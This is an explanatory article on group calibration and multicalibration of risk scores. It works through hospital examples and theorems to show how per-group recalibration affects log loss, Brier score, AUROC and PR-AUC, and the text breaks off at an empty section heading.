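# Does calibrating a model for every group harm its overall performance? Group calibration, log loss and PR-AUC

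## Group calibration and the performance measures it is said to harm

A risk model uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a patient returning to hospital or a borrower defaulting. This estimate, or score, can be accurate for one group of people and inaccurate for another. For example, among people with a score of 20%, the actual rate may be 10% in one group and 30% in another. A regulator, an ethics board or the team's own management may then ask for a correction, so that a score of 20% corresponds to an actual rate of 20% in every group. Statisticians call this property group calibration.

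The team that has to make the correction usually has other targets too. It may have spent months lowering the model's log loss, which reflects how far the probabilities lie from what happened, or raising its PR-AUC, which reflects how well the model puts the likely cases at the top of a list. Whether group calibration harms either measure depends on exactly what it requires and what the measure responds to. Harm seems plausible because group calibration looks like an added constraint, and constraints normally make other targets harder to reach.

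### Calibration, overall and by group

A hypothetical hospital scores 2,000 patients, half from group A and half from group B, for their risk of readmission within a month. Its base model, the trained predictor before any correction, gives half of each group a score of 0.2 and the other half a score of 0.4.

| Group | Score | Patients | Readmitted | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
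| A | 0.4 | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| B | 0.2 | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| B | 0.4 | 500 | 275 | 55% |

Each row is a cell, which consists of the cases in one group that have the same score (or, with finer scores, fall in the same narrow range). The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. It is 17.5% in A, 42.5% in B and 30% in the whole hospital.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. In symbols, $P(Y=1 \mid R=r)=r$ for every score $r$, where $R$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. The hospital's model is calibrated overall, since 200 of the 1,000 patients with a score of 0.2 return, as do 400 of the 1,000 with a score of 0.4. Group calibration requires the same within each group $g$, $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g)=r$, and the model fails this condition in all four cells. It overstates risk at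 both scores in A and understates it at both scores in B, by amounts that cancel when the groups are pooled. In principle, the remedy is to replace each cell's score with the cell's observed rate, which gives 0.10 and 0.25 in A, and 0.30 and 0.55 in B. This is a form of post-processing, which corrects a trained model's outputs without retraining it.

A score that is calibrated for a group can still be wrong for smaller groups within it. Suppose that half of the 500 patients in group B who now have a score of 0.30 are over 65, and that 40% of these older patients return, compared with 20% of the younger ones. The corrected score matches the overall rate for these 500 patients, but it is too low for the older patients and too high for the younger ones. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires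 a predictor to be calibrated, to within a small tolerance α, on every group in a large collection at once. The groups may overlap. The collection could contain, for example, every sufficiently large group defined by a combination of four attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 3,360 such combinations, far more than the two groups A and B.

Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong can be made into a group of their own. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a computation of bounded complexity can identify from the data.

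Before any correction, many models are already closer to group calibration than the hospital's is. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, trained models without fairness constraints on census data and criminal defendants' records. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for many choices of group, even when group membership was not an input. This result depends on the features containing most of the relevant information. If group membership helps predict the outcome and the features do not reveal it, large calibration errors can remain.

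### Why calibration counts as a fairness property, and why it is not enough

The fairness argument is easiest to see when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to every patient whose predicted risk is 25% or higher. Under the base model, the 500 patients in group B with a score of 0.2 get no visit, although their real risk is 30% and 150 of them will return within the month. Patients in group A with a score of 0.4 do get a visit, at a real risk of 25%. The understated scores have the same effect as a stricter standard for group B, even though nobody set one.

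When a score is used to punish people rather than to provide a service, it harms the group whose risk it overstates. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to rate defendants' risk of reoffending, did not account for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that, in data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone above a single cut-off would have detained some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

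*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) argues that if people from two groups share a score but differ in actual risk, whoever uses the score has a reason to treat them differently because of their group. Calibration within groups removes that reason. Liu and colleagues trace group calibration to the 1960s literature on educational testing, which compared how well test scores predicted results in different groups. They credit its revival to the dispute over the COMPAS tool, whose developers answered a charge of racial bias by pointing out that the scores were calibrated by race.

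A calibrated score can still serve people badly. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and so bases its risk estimates on postal district alone. If black and white applicants within a district default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both. If black applicants also tend to live in districts with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including those whose income or credit history would have shown them to be safe. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues criticize a model that gives every member of a group the group's average for the same reason. It is perfectly calibrated but disadvantages the members who would have repaid. Such models lack refinement, the capacity of the scores to separate cases with different outcomes, whatever probabilities are attached to the scores. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk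 score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) therefore ask that a fair risk model have, across groups, similar calibration and a similar ability to tell positive cases from negative ones.

The recorded outcome may also be flawed. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests reproduces that difference. Calibration also does not ensure equal error rates across groups, and it generally conflicts with them when the groups' base rates differ.

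Hu's objection is more fundamental because it challenges the claim, often made by defenders of group calibration, that it makes scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. A 70-year-old patient in group B belongs to B, where a score of 0.30 corresponds to a 30% rate, and also to the over-65s in B, where it corresponds to a 40% rate. Calibration for B does not make 30% the right reading for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Multicalibration reduces the problem by checking many more groups, but it can't remove it, because some groups always lie outside the collection. The objection does not apply to the nurse's visits, however. Group B as a whole received too few of them, and correcting its scores would fix that even if the scores remained imprecise about individuals within the group.

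### Measures that use the probabilities

Log loss and the Brier score compare each predicted probability $p_i$ with what happened, $y_i$, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both log loss and the Brier score. A patient with a score of 0.8 who returns adds 0.22 to the log-loss sum and 0.04 to the Brier sum; if she stays well, she adds 1.61 and 0.64. A prediction of 0.999 for something that does not happen adds 6.9 to the log-loss sum, and this penalty grows without limit as the prediction approaches 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Both measures are strictly proper, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and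 colleagues, 2024) defines as having an expected value that is best only when the predictions are the correct probabilities. Both also mix calibration with refinement, so a change in either measure is not enough to tell whether calibration or refinement changed.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its size:

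$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b\,\bigr|$$

The ECE is 0 for the whole hospital. In group A it is 0.125, the average of 0.10 and 0.15, and it happens to be the same in group B. The worst-group calibration error is the largest calibration error among the groups examined, so it is also 0.125 here.

Small groups distort these figures. If 20 patients each have a true risk of 30%, their observed rate will differ from 30% by about 8 percentage points on average, through chance alone. For 2,000 patients, the average difference is less than 1 point. Petersen and colleagues warn that standard estimates of calibration error therefore make small groups look worse calibrated than large ones. Taking the largest error across many groups makes the problem worse, because that error tends to come from a small group whose observed rate was far off by chance.

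*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, offers one way round this. It measures a group's error by finding the range of scores over which the total difference between predictions and outcomes is largest, then dividing that total by the number of cases in the group. This measure, called the estimated cumulative calibration error, needs no bins. The paper then divides each group's error by the spread that chance would produce in a group of that size, and reports the largest result over all groups as the multicalibration error (MCE). An error of 0.05 might be 20 times the chance spread in one dataset and twice the chance spread in another. MCE therefore measures the strength of the evidence that some group is miscalibrated, rather than the size of the miscalibration.

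### Measures that use only the ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A useless model gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of cases above a cut-off that are truly positive, and recall is the share of all positive cases that lie above it. Moving the cut-off from the top of the list to the bottom traces the curve. The area is usually computed as average precision, which averages the precision at each cut-off, weighted by the recall gained there. A useless model gets a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, so 0.30 would be poor at this hospital but very good for a disease that affects one person in a thousand.

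McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Pick a positive case at random and use its score $t$ as the cut-off. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of negative cases above it, $P(R>t)$ the share of all cases above it, and $\pi$ the base rate. Then, averaging over positive cases,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{FPR}(t)\bigr], \qquad \text{PR-AUC} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(R>t)}\right]$$

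PR-AUC differs from AUROC because it divides by $P(R>t)$. Near the top of the list, few cases are above the cut-off, so the divisor is small and a false positive lowers PR-AUC a lot. Further down, a false positive has little effect. AUROC weights all false positives equally. Since members of a group with a high base rate tend to fill the top of the list, PR-AUC is more sensitive to how well the model ranks that group, and McDermott and colleagues advise against using it where fairness between groups matters.

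Neither formula contains the probabilities themselves, so dividing every score by 100 leaves both areas unchanged, even though the resulting scores are far too low as probabilities.

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, falls between the two families. The predicted probabilities affect it only by which side of a threshold they fall on. Accuracy can therefore mislead when someone recalibrates a model, as a medical example shows.

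### One correction for everybody, or one for each group

The two standard methods of recalibration are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's score. Its common form computes the new probability $q$ from the old probability $p$ as $\text{logit}(q)=a+b\,\text{logit}(p)$, where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. If patients with a predicted probability of 0.3 return more often than patients at 0.4, it merges the two sets and gives both their joint rate.

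Van Calster and colleagues applied a Platt-type correction to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer, which was 23% more than ADNEX had predicted before the correction.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| PR-AUC | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |

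Log loss also improved, from about 0.41 to 0.38 per patient. The two areas did not change because the fitted $b$ was positive, which makes the map strictly increasing. The map therefore preserves the order of the scores, so every cut-off on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one with the same women above it, and both curves stay the same. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can merge them into ties, which can shift both areas slightly.

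Accuracy fell because the corrected risks were higher, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The published rates imply that missed cancers fell from 20 to 7 and false alarms rose from 164 to 269. A team looking only at accuracy would have rejected the correction, because accuracy weights these errors equally. But a 10% threshold makes sense only for a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm. On that weighting, finding 13 more cancers justifies up to 117 more false alarms, and the correction added 105, so it gave a small gain.

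The standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, would leave the invented hospital's scores unchanged, because they ignore groups and the scores are already calibrated overall. The hospital needs one map for group A (0.2 becomes 0.10, 0.4 becomes 0.25) and another for group B (0.2 becomes 0.30, 0.4 becomes 0.55). Each map is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order within its group and therefore that group's own AUROC and PR-AUC. But the order between the groups changes. Patients in group A with an old score of 0.4 used to rank above patients in group B with 0.2, and now they rank below them, at 0.25 against 0.30.

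| Measure, all 2,000 patients | Base model | One map per group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Log loss | 0.587 | 0.547 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.184 |
| AUROC | 0.619 | 0.708 |
| PR-AUC (average precision) | 0.367 | 0.460 |
| Worst-group calibration error | 0.125 | 0 |

Every measure improves, but the example favors calibration because the hospital corrects its scores using the exact rates of the same patients it then evaluates them on. A real team estimates the maps from past records and applies them to new people, and the estimates can be wrong. If the hospital swapped its two maps, giving A's patients the probabilities meant for B's and vice versa, the order within each group would stay the same, but the overall AUROC would drop to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

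### What practitioners say they fear

Tax and colleagues give three reasons why industry has been slow to adopt multicalibration. First, existing methods require engineers to define each protected group by a membership rule, such as being an adult in the United States. Engineers often do not know which groups to list, or have to revise the list when law or policy changes. Second, the methods scale poorly. The original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, needs an amount of computation that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Third, the methods may harm log loss and PR-AUC, for instance by overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data that do not recur in new cases.

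The fear of harm seems to have been particularly important. Tax and colleagues write that engineers at Meta cared about multicalibration but would not accept any worsening of log loss or PR-AUC, because many of them believe that these measures track the company's main business results. *Beyond average* (Barlow and Titherington, 2026), an account of the project from the London School of Economics, likewise calls the lack of a safety guarantee perhaps the most critical of the three obstacles. This evidence comes from the developers of a competing algorithm and from one of their universities, not from an industry survey, and the three obstacles match the new product's three selling points. Still, it describes a reluctance that persisted despite earlier theoretical work. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had argued in the paper that introduced multicalibration that post-processing could achieve it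 with essentially no loss of accuracy, but they measured accuracy as squared distance from the true probabilities, which is closely related to the Brier score rather than to log loss or PR-AUC.

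## What theory says about log loss and the Brier score

A team that knew the true rate in every cell could calculate exactly how group calibration changes log loss and the Brier score, and would find that both fall or stay the same. This also holds with thousands of overlapping groups, though it is harder to prove. Related theorems show, in the other direction, that a model whose loss is close to the lowest possible must already be roughly group-calibrated, which leaves little to correct.

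### Two groups and four cells

Groups A and B have 200 people each. A model gives half of each group a score of 0.6 and the other half a score of 0.3. Of the 200 people with a score of 0.6, 120 turn out positive, as do 60 of the 200 with a score of 0.3, so the model is calibrated overall. But within each group, both scores differ from the observed rate by 20 percentage points. The table gives the average loss per person in each cell (one group at one score), before and after the team replaces the score with the cell's observed rate.

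| Cell | Score | Positives per 100 | Log loss before | Log loss after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.6 | 40 | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| A, low | 0.3 | 10 | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| B, high | 0.6 | 80 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B, low | 0.3 | 50 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | | 45 | 0.642 | 0.548 | 0.225 | 0.185 |

In the first row, a score of 0.6 adds −ln 0.6 = 0.511 to the log-loss sum for each of the 40 positives and −ln 0.4 = 0.916 for each of the 60 negatives, which averages to 0.754. Correcting the score to 0.4 swaps the two penalties, and since there are more negatives than positives, the average drops to 0.673. The Brier score drops from (40 × 0.16 + 60 × 0.36)/100 = 0.28 to (40 × 0.36 + 60 × 0.16)/100 = 0.24.

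Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 65% to 70%. The base model predicts a positive outcome for both high-scoring cells and a negative one for both low-scoring cells, which is right for 40 + 80 + 90 + 50 = 260 of the 400 people. After the correction, A's high scorers fall below the threshold, so the model is right about 60 of them instead of 40. The number of correct predictions in the other cells stays the same. B's low scorers now score exactly 0.5, but either prediction is right for half of them. Correcting scores to the true rates cannot lower accuracy at this threshold, because each cell then gets the prediction that is right for most of its members. This guarantee doesn't hold at other thresholds, as the ovarian tumour model showed. As at the hospital, the correction also changes how members of one group rank against members of the other, which raises AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78.

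### Why both losses fall

Take any cell that contains a share $w$ of the population. Each person's residual is the outcome minus the score, $y_i-p_i$, and $r$ is the average residual in the cell. If the team adds the same amount $\delta$ to every score in the cell, the cell's average squared error becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-p_i-\delta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2-2\delta r+\delta^2 .$$

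The right-hand side is lowest at $\delta=r$, where it is $r^2$ below its starting value. The whole population's Brier score therefore falls by $w r^2$. In the example, $r$ is −0.2 in A's cells and +0.2 in B's, and each cell holds a quarter of the people. The total fall is therefore 4 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.04, as in the table.

If the team's estimate of $r$ is off by $e$, the correction lowers the cell's squared error by $r^2-e^2$, so it helps whenever the estimation error is smaller than the miscalibration. This holds even if the scores in the cell differ. If the shift takes some of them below 0 or above 1, moving those scores to the nearest limit only brings them closer to the true probabilities.

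Log loss needs one more condition. Suppose everyone in the cell has the same score $p$ and the true rate is $q$. Replacing $p$ with $q$ lowers the cell's expected log loss by

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, the extra log loss from forecasting $p$ when the true probability is $q$. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. In the four cells of the example it is 0.081, 0.116, 0.092 and 0.087, and their average is 0.094, the fall in log loss shown in the table. All four scores are off by 20 percentage points, but log loss falls most for A's low scorers because the same error adds more log loss near 0 or 1. Pinsker's inequality implies that $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is at least $2(q-p)^2$, so in cells where every case has the same score, log loss falls by at least twice as much as the Brier score.

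The condition that everyone in a cell has the same score matters in practice because teams often group similar scores into one cell. For example, half the people in a cell might have a score of 0.01 and a true rate of 0.02, while the other half have a score of 0.09 and a true rate of 0.04. The average score is 0.05 and the average rate is 0.03, so the correction subtracts 0.02 from every score. The first half's scores fall below 0 and are clipped to 0. A single positive case among them then makes the log loss infinite, even though the correction improves the Brier score.

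Shifting the log-odds of the scores avoids this problem. The slope of log loss with respect to a person's log-odds is $p_i-y_i$. At the shift that minimises the cell's log loss, these slopes average zero, so the average residual is zero too. The log loss cannot go up, because a shift of zero is also allowed.

### Where the improvement comes from

The base model in the example was calibrated overall, so it may seem odd that a calibration step could improve it so much. The explanation lies in a standard way of splitting a proper score, which Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, state for proper losses in general. Let $S$ be the score and $C$ the rate of positive outcomes among everyone who has that score. Then

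$$\text{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-C)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(1-C)\bigr],\qquad \text{Log loss}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(C\,\|\,S)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(C)\bigr],$$

where $H(C)=-C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C)$ is the entropy, the log loss that remains when the forecaster knows the exact rate. The first term in each sum is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error, which is large when people with the same score have mixed outcomes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general consist of these two parts.

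For the example's base model the calibration error is zero, and the whole 0.642 counts as refinement error. Group calibration reduced it by drawing on a fact that the scores had left out, namely which group each person belongs to. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an identity that makes this visible. It splits the loss once more each time the forecaster learns something extra. If the forecaster starts with the score and then learns the group $G$, the identity for log loss is

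$$\text{Log loss}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(C\,\|\,S)\bigr]+I(Y;G\mid S)+H(Y\mid S,G).$$

The middle term is the mutual information between outcome and group among people with the same score, which is how much learning someone's group reduces the uncertainty about their outcome. The last term is the uncertainty that remains. In the example, the log loss splits into 0.642 = 0 + 0.094 + 0.548, and the Brier score splits into 0.225 = 0 + 0.040 + 0.185.

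Platt scaling and isotonic regression can remove only the first term, whereas a separate map for each group removes the first two. Neither term can be negative, so there is no trade-off at this level. The correction lowers the loss unless the scores are already calibrated within each group, in which case the loss stays the same.

The middle term is one part of what statisticians call grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes grouping loss as the variation in true probabilities among people who get the same score from the model. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) cites earlier advice to reduce it by training a new model. That advice is sound when the source of the variation is unknown, but post-processing is enough when the variation is between known groups, because the correction can take group membership as a second input.

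The loss also depends on how a team achieves group calibration. Giving everyone their group's base rate, 25% in A and 65% in B, would calibrate the scores for each group, with a log loss of 0.605 and a Brier score of 0.2075. This improves on the base model because the groups differ so much, but it misses much of the improvement that the cell-by-cell correction achieves. In an example where the original scores separated people better within each group, using base rates would make the loss worse.

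### Correcting thousands of overlapping groups

With two separate groups, one pass through the cells calibrates both. When groups overlap, it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Raising the scores of women in some range may miscalibrate the scores of people over 65, and correcting those may miscalibrate the women's scores again. Each correction also changes people's scores, which moves them into different cells.

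The original multicalibration algorithm, known as HKRR after its four inventors, deals with this by brute repetition. A user supplies a collection of groups, each containing at least a share γ of the population, a tolerance α, and a width λ that divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5.
2. For each group and each interval, form the cell of group members whose current predictions lie in that interval. Skip it if it contains less than a share αλ of the group.
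3. Compare the cell's average prediction with an estimate of its true rate. If they differ by less than α/2, leave the cell alone. If they differ by more than α, correct it. In between, either response is acceptable.
4. To correct a cell, add the estimated difference to every prediction in it, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
5. Keep going through the groups and intervals until a complete pass makes no correction.
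6. Replace the predictions in each interval with their average.

To prove that step 5 ends, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues track the average squared distance $\Phi$ between the predictions and the true probabilities. The expected Brier score equals $\Phi$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the predictor, so lowering $\Phi$ lowers the expected Brier score by the same amount. The algorithm corrects a cell only if its average residual is at least α/2 in size, and it estimates that residual to within α/4. By the formula $r^2-e^2$, the average squared distance within the cell falls by at least α²/4 − α²/16 = 3α²/16. The cell contains at least a share αλγ of the population, so each correction lowers $\Phi$ by at least 3α³λγ/16.

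A correction for women may undo some of the calibration of the over-65s, but it cannot undo the fall in $\Phi$. $\Phi$ cannot go below zero, and it starts at no more than 1/4 because no probability is further than 1/2 from 0.5. The algorithm therefore makes at most 4/(3α³λγ) corrections, or about 133,000 when α, λ and γ are all 0.1. This limit does not depend on the number of groups, although more groups make each pass longer.

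In the two-group example, HKRR makes only four corrections if the team starts from the base model's scores instead of 0.5. Each correction lowers the Brier score by 0.01, so it falls from 0.225 to 0.185 overall. Starting from an existing model also limits the possible harm, because every correction reduces the squared error and only the averaging in step 6 can increase it, by moving predictions within an interval of width λ.

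Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not depend on the starting point. It requires the final predictor to be calibrated on one more family of sets, each made up of people to whom the base model gave similar scores. The squared error then improves by at least the average squared change in the predictions, minus 4α + λ, so large enough changes must be improvements. But with α and λ at 0.01, the slack of 4α + λ is 0.05, which is more than the entire gain of 0.04 in the example. For an outcome that affects 1% of people, predicting 1% for everyone already has a Brier score of about 0.01, so a slack of 0.05 rules out very little. A smaller α tightens the guarantee, but the number of recorded outcomes the theorem requires grows as $\alpha^{-11/2}$, and halving both α and λ multiplies it by about 45.

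### Low loss implies approximate group calibration

The argument also works in reverse. A large, badly miscalibrated cell is an opportunity to lower the loss, so a model whose loss is almost as low as it can be has no such cell. Liu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let $L$ be the model's expected loss and $L^*$ the loss of the best possible prediction from the features and group membership together. Define the calibration gap as the average absolute difference between a person's score and the true rate in their cell. Then

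$$\text{gap}\le 4\sqrt{\frac{L-L^*}{\kappa}},\qquad \text{gap within group } a\le 2\sqrt{\frac{L-L^*}{\kappa\,P(G=a)}} .$$

The constant κ measures how fast the loss rises as predictions move away from the best ones. It is 1 for squared error and 2 for log loss with natural logarithms. Liu and colleagues give 2/ln 2, the value for base-2 logarithms. The theorem also assumes two regularity conditions, which both losses meet.

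In the example, $L-L^*$ is 0.04 for the Brier score if nothing beyond score and group helps predict a person's outcome. The first bound is then 0.8, which is too loose to be useful, but its factor of 4 is larger than necessary. The error in a cell is the average of its members' individual errors, so the gap can't exceed the average distance between the scores and the best predictions. For squared error, that distance is at most $\sqrt{L-L^*}$, which is 0.2, exactly the gap in the example.

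The square root cannot be removed. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which a model trained on $n$ people has an excess loss of order $1/n$ and a calibration gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. A model with an excess Brier score of 0.0001, which most teams would consider negligible, can still give scores that are off by one percentage point on average.

The protection has a more serious gap for small groups, as the $P(G=a)$ in the second bound shows. If a group makes up 1% of the population and all its scores are 20 percentage points too low, the error adds only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to the overall Brier score. A team that watches the overall loss would hardly notice the problem or the improvement from fixing it.

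Whether ordinary training gets close to $L^*$ depends on three things, which Liu and colleagues separate for squared error:

$$L-L^*=\underbrace{(L-L_{\text{class}})}_{\text{limited data}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{class}}-L_{\text{features}})}_{\text{limited model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(\text{best prediction}\mid \text{features})\bigr]}_{\text{group not visible in the features}}$$

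Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest loss that this type of model can reach, and $L_{\text{features}}$ is the lowest loss that any model can reach from the features alone. More data shrinks the first part and a more flexible model shrinks the second, but neither reduces the third. Suppose that in the two-group example the features distinguish only high from low scorers. The best prediction then depends on a group that the model cannot see. It is 0.4 or 0.8 for a high scorer and 0.1 or 0.5 for a low scorer, with a variance of 0.04 in each case. The whole excess loss comes from the third part. The base model is already the best that anyone could train on those features, so further training would not make it group-calibrated.

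Nobody knows $L^*$ for a real problem, so a condition that refers to it is hard to check. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses a local condition instead: no smooth adjustment of the model's outputs would reduce its loss by much, where "smooth" means that similar scores receive similar adjustments. Models that meet this condition are nearly calibrated overall, and vice versa. This could explain why well-trained neural networks are sometimes calibrated without special effort, but the result does not cover calibration within separate groups.

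*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), also by Błasiok and colleagues, starts from a general form of the cell correction. Let $c$ be any function of a person's features and score with values between −1 and 1, and let β be the average product of $c$ and the residual. Adding β$c$ to the predictions lowers the squared error by at least β². If $c$ is 1 inside a cell and 0 outside, β is the cell's share times its average residual.

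Suppose that a small neural network can compute $c$. Attaching it to the main network produces a slightly larger network with a lower loss. The lowest loss attainable at each size lies between 0 and 1 and cannot rise as networks grow, so only about 1/α such enlargements can lower it by more than α. At most sizes, then, a slightly larger network would hardly do better. A network at one of those sizes, trained to within ε of the lowest loss for its size, has a multicalibration error of order $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ on groups that small networks can identify. The reasoning is the same as for HKRR, with network size in place of the number of corrections. The theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network, which no known training method guarantees.

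Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, obtain a similar result for a procedure that a team can actually run. They take a trained model and fit an ensemble of small decision trees to correct its outputs. Each tree makes two splits, one on the model's score and one on group membership, and the ensemble as a whole minimises squared error. The theorem depends on a condition that they call loss saturation: running the whole correction a second time would lower the squared error by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$. The multicalibration error is then at most

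$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}+\varepsilon_{\text{round}}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{round}}$ is the extra loss from rounding the scores in order to measure the error. The proof takes two steps. If the rounded scores had an error above α, another correction could lower their loss by more than α². Saturation limits that fall to $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}+\varepsilon_{\text{round}}$, so α² cannot be larger than this sum.

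The advantage of this condition is that a team can test it by running the procedure again and comparing losses on held-out data. Jin and colleagues did so and found that the condition held on all their datasets. The square root again makes the test demanding, since guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires the two terms to total no more than 0.0001. Ordinary training alone was often not enough in their experiments, because it left multicalibration errors that the additional trees removed.

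### What the 2026 results on boosting add

Jin and colleagues assume that one round of correction is enough. Meta's MCGRAD algorithm runs several, and each round fits a new set of boosted trees with the current prediction as an extra feature. The trees can then find combinations of score and features where the model is miscalibrated, without needing a list of groups. Using several rounds complicates the theory, because each round changes the predictions and therefore the cells that the next round has to correct.

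In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), mostly the same Meta researchers, prove that the process converges. If the fitting within a round is exact, the new predictions leave no residual error on the cells defined by the old predictions. Once the predictions barely change between rounds, the old and new cells are almost the same, so the model is nearly multicalibrated on the training data. The proof that the changes shrink uses the training loss as HKRR use $\Phi$. Each round lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared change in the predictions, and the loss cannot fall below zero. After $T$ rounds, the smallest change so far is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the multicalibration error in that round has the same order. For squared error, the changes shrink much faster, by a constant factor per round, provided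 that the trees respond smoothly to changes in the prediction.

The training log loss never increases from one round to the next if the steps are small enough and the fitting is exact. The proof also requires that predictions stay away from 0 and 1, where the log-loss curve flattens out when plotted against log-odds.

Haimovich and colleagues also bound the log-loss version of the multicalibration error on the whole population, not just the training data. With $n$ training cases and $p$ possible tree-like components, the bound is of order $(p/n)^{1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The result assumes that each component's output varies smoothly with the current prediction. They acknowledge that ordinary decision trees don't fit this assumption, because their output jumps at split points.

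*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) studies a wider family of algorithms that repeatedly find the worst remaining violation and correct it. It shows that such an algorithm, if run indefinitely with full knowledge of the population, approaches the lowest-loss predictor that can be reached by adding permitted corrections to the base model. The excess loss over this limit falls at least as fast as $1/B$ after $B$ corrections, and for squared error it shrinks by at least a constant factor with each correction. The proof assumes that each search finds a correction at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one available.

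In this ideal setting, pursuing multicalibration is equivalent to minimising the loss. Except for a few finite-sample bounds, such as the one by Haimovich and colleagues, all these theorems assume either that the true rates are known or that training comes close to an optimum. In Ye and Li's own simulations with limited samples, however, dividing the data into more groups and finer score ranges improved calibration but sometimes slightly raised the overall squared error. Stopping the corrections early limited that increase.

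## What theory says about PR-AUC and AUROC

Log loss is calculated from each person's probability separately, so correcting group A's scores cannot change group B's contribution. AUROC and PR-AUC depend on how people rank against one another, including how members of A rank against members of B. Correcting each group separately can therefore change both measures, as it did at the hospital, even if the order within each group stays the same. If the team knows the exact rates, the correction cannot worsen the overall ranking. But the people who benefit may all belong to one group, which the pooled figure does not show.

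### Reordering the four cells

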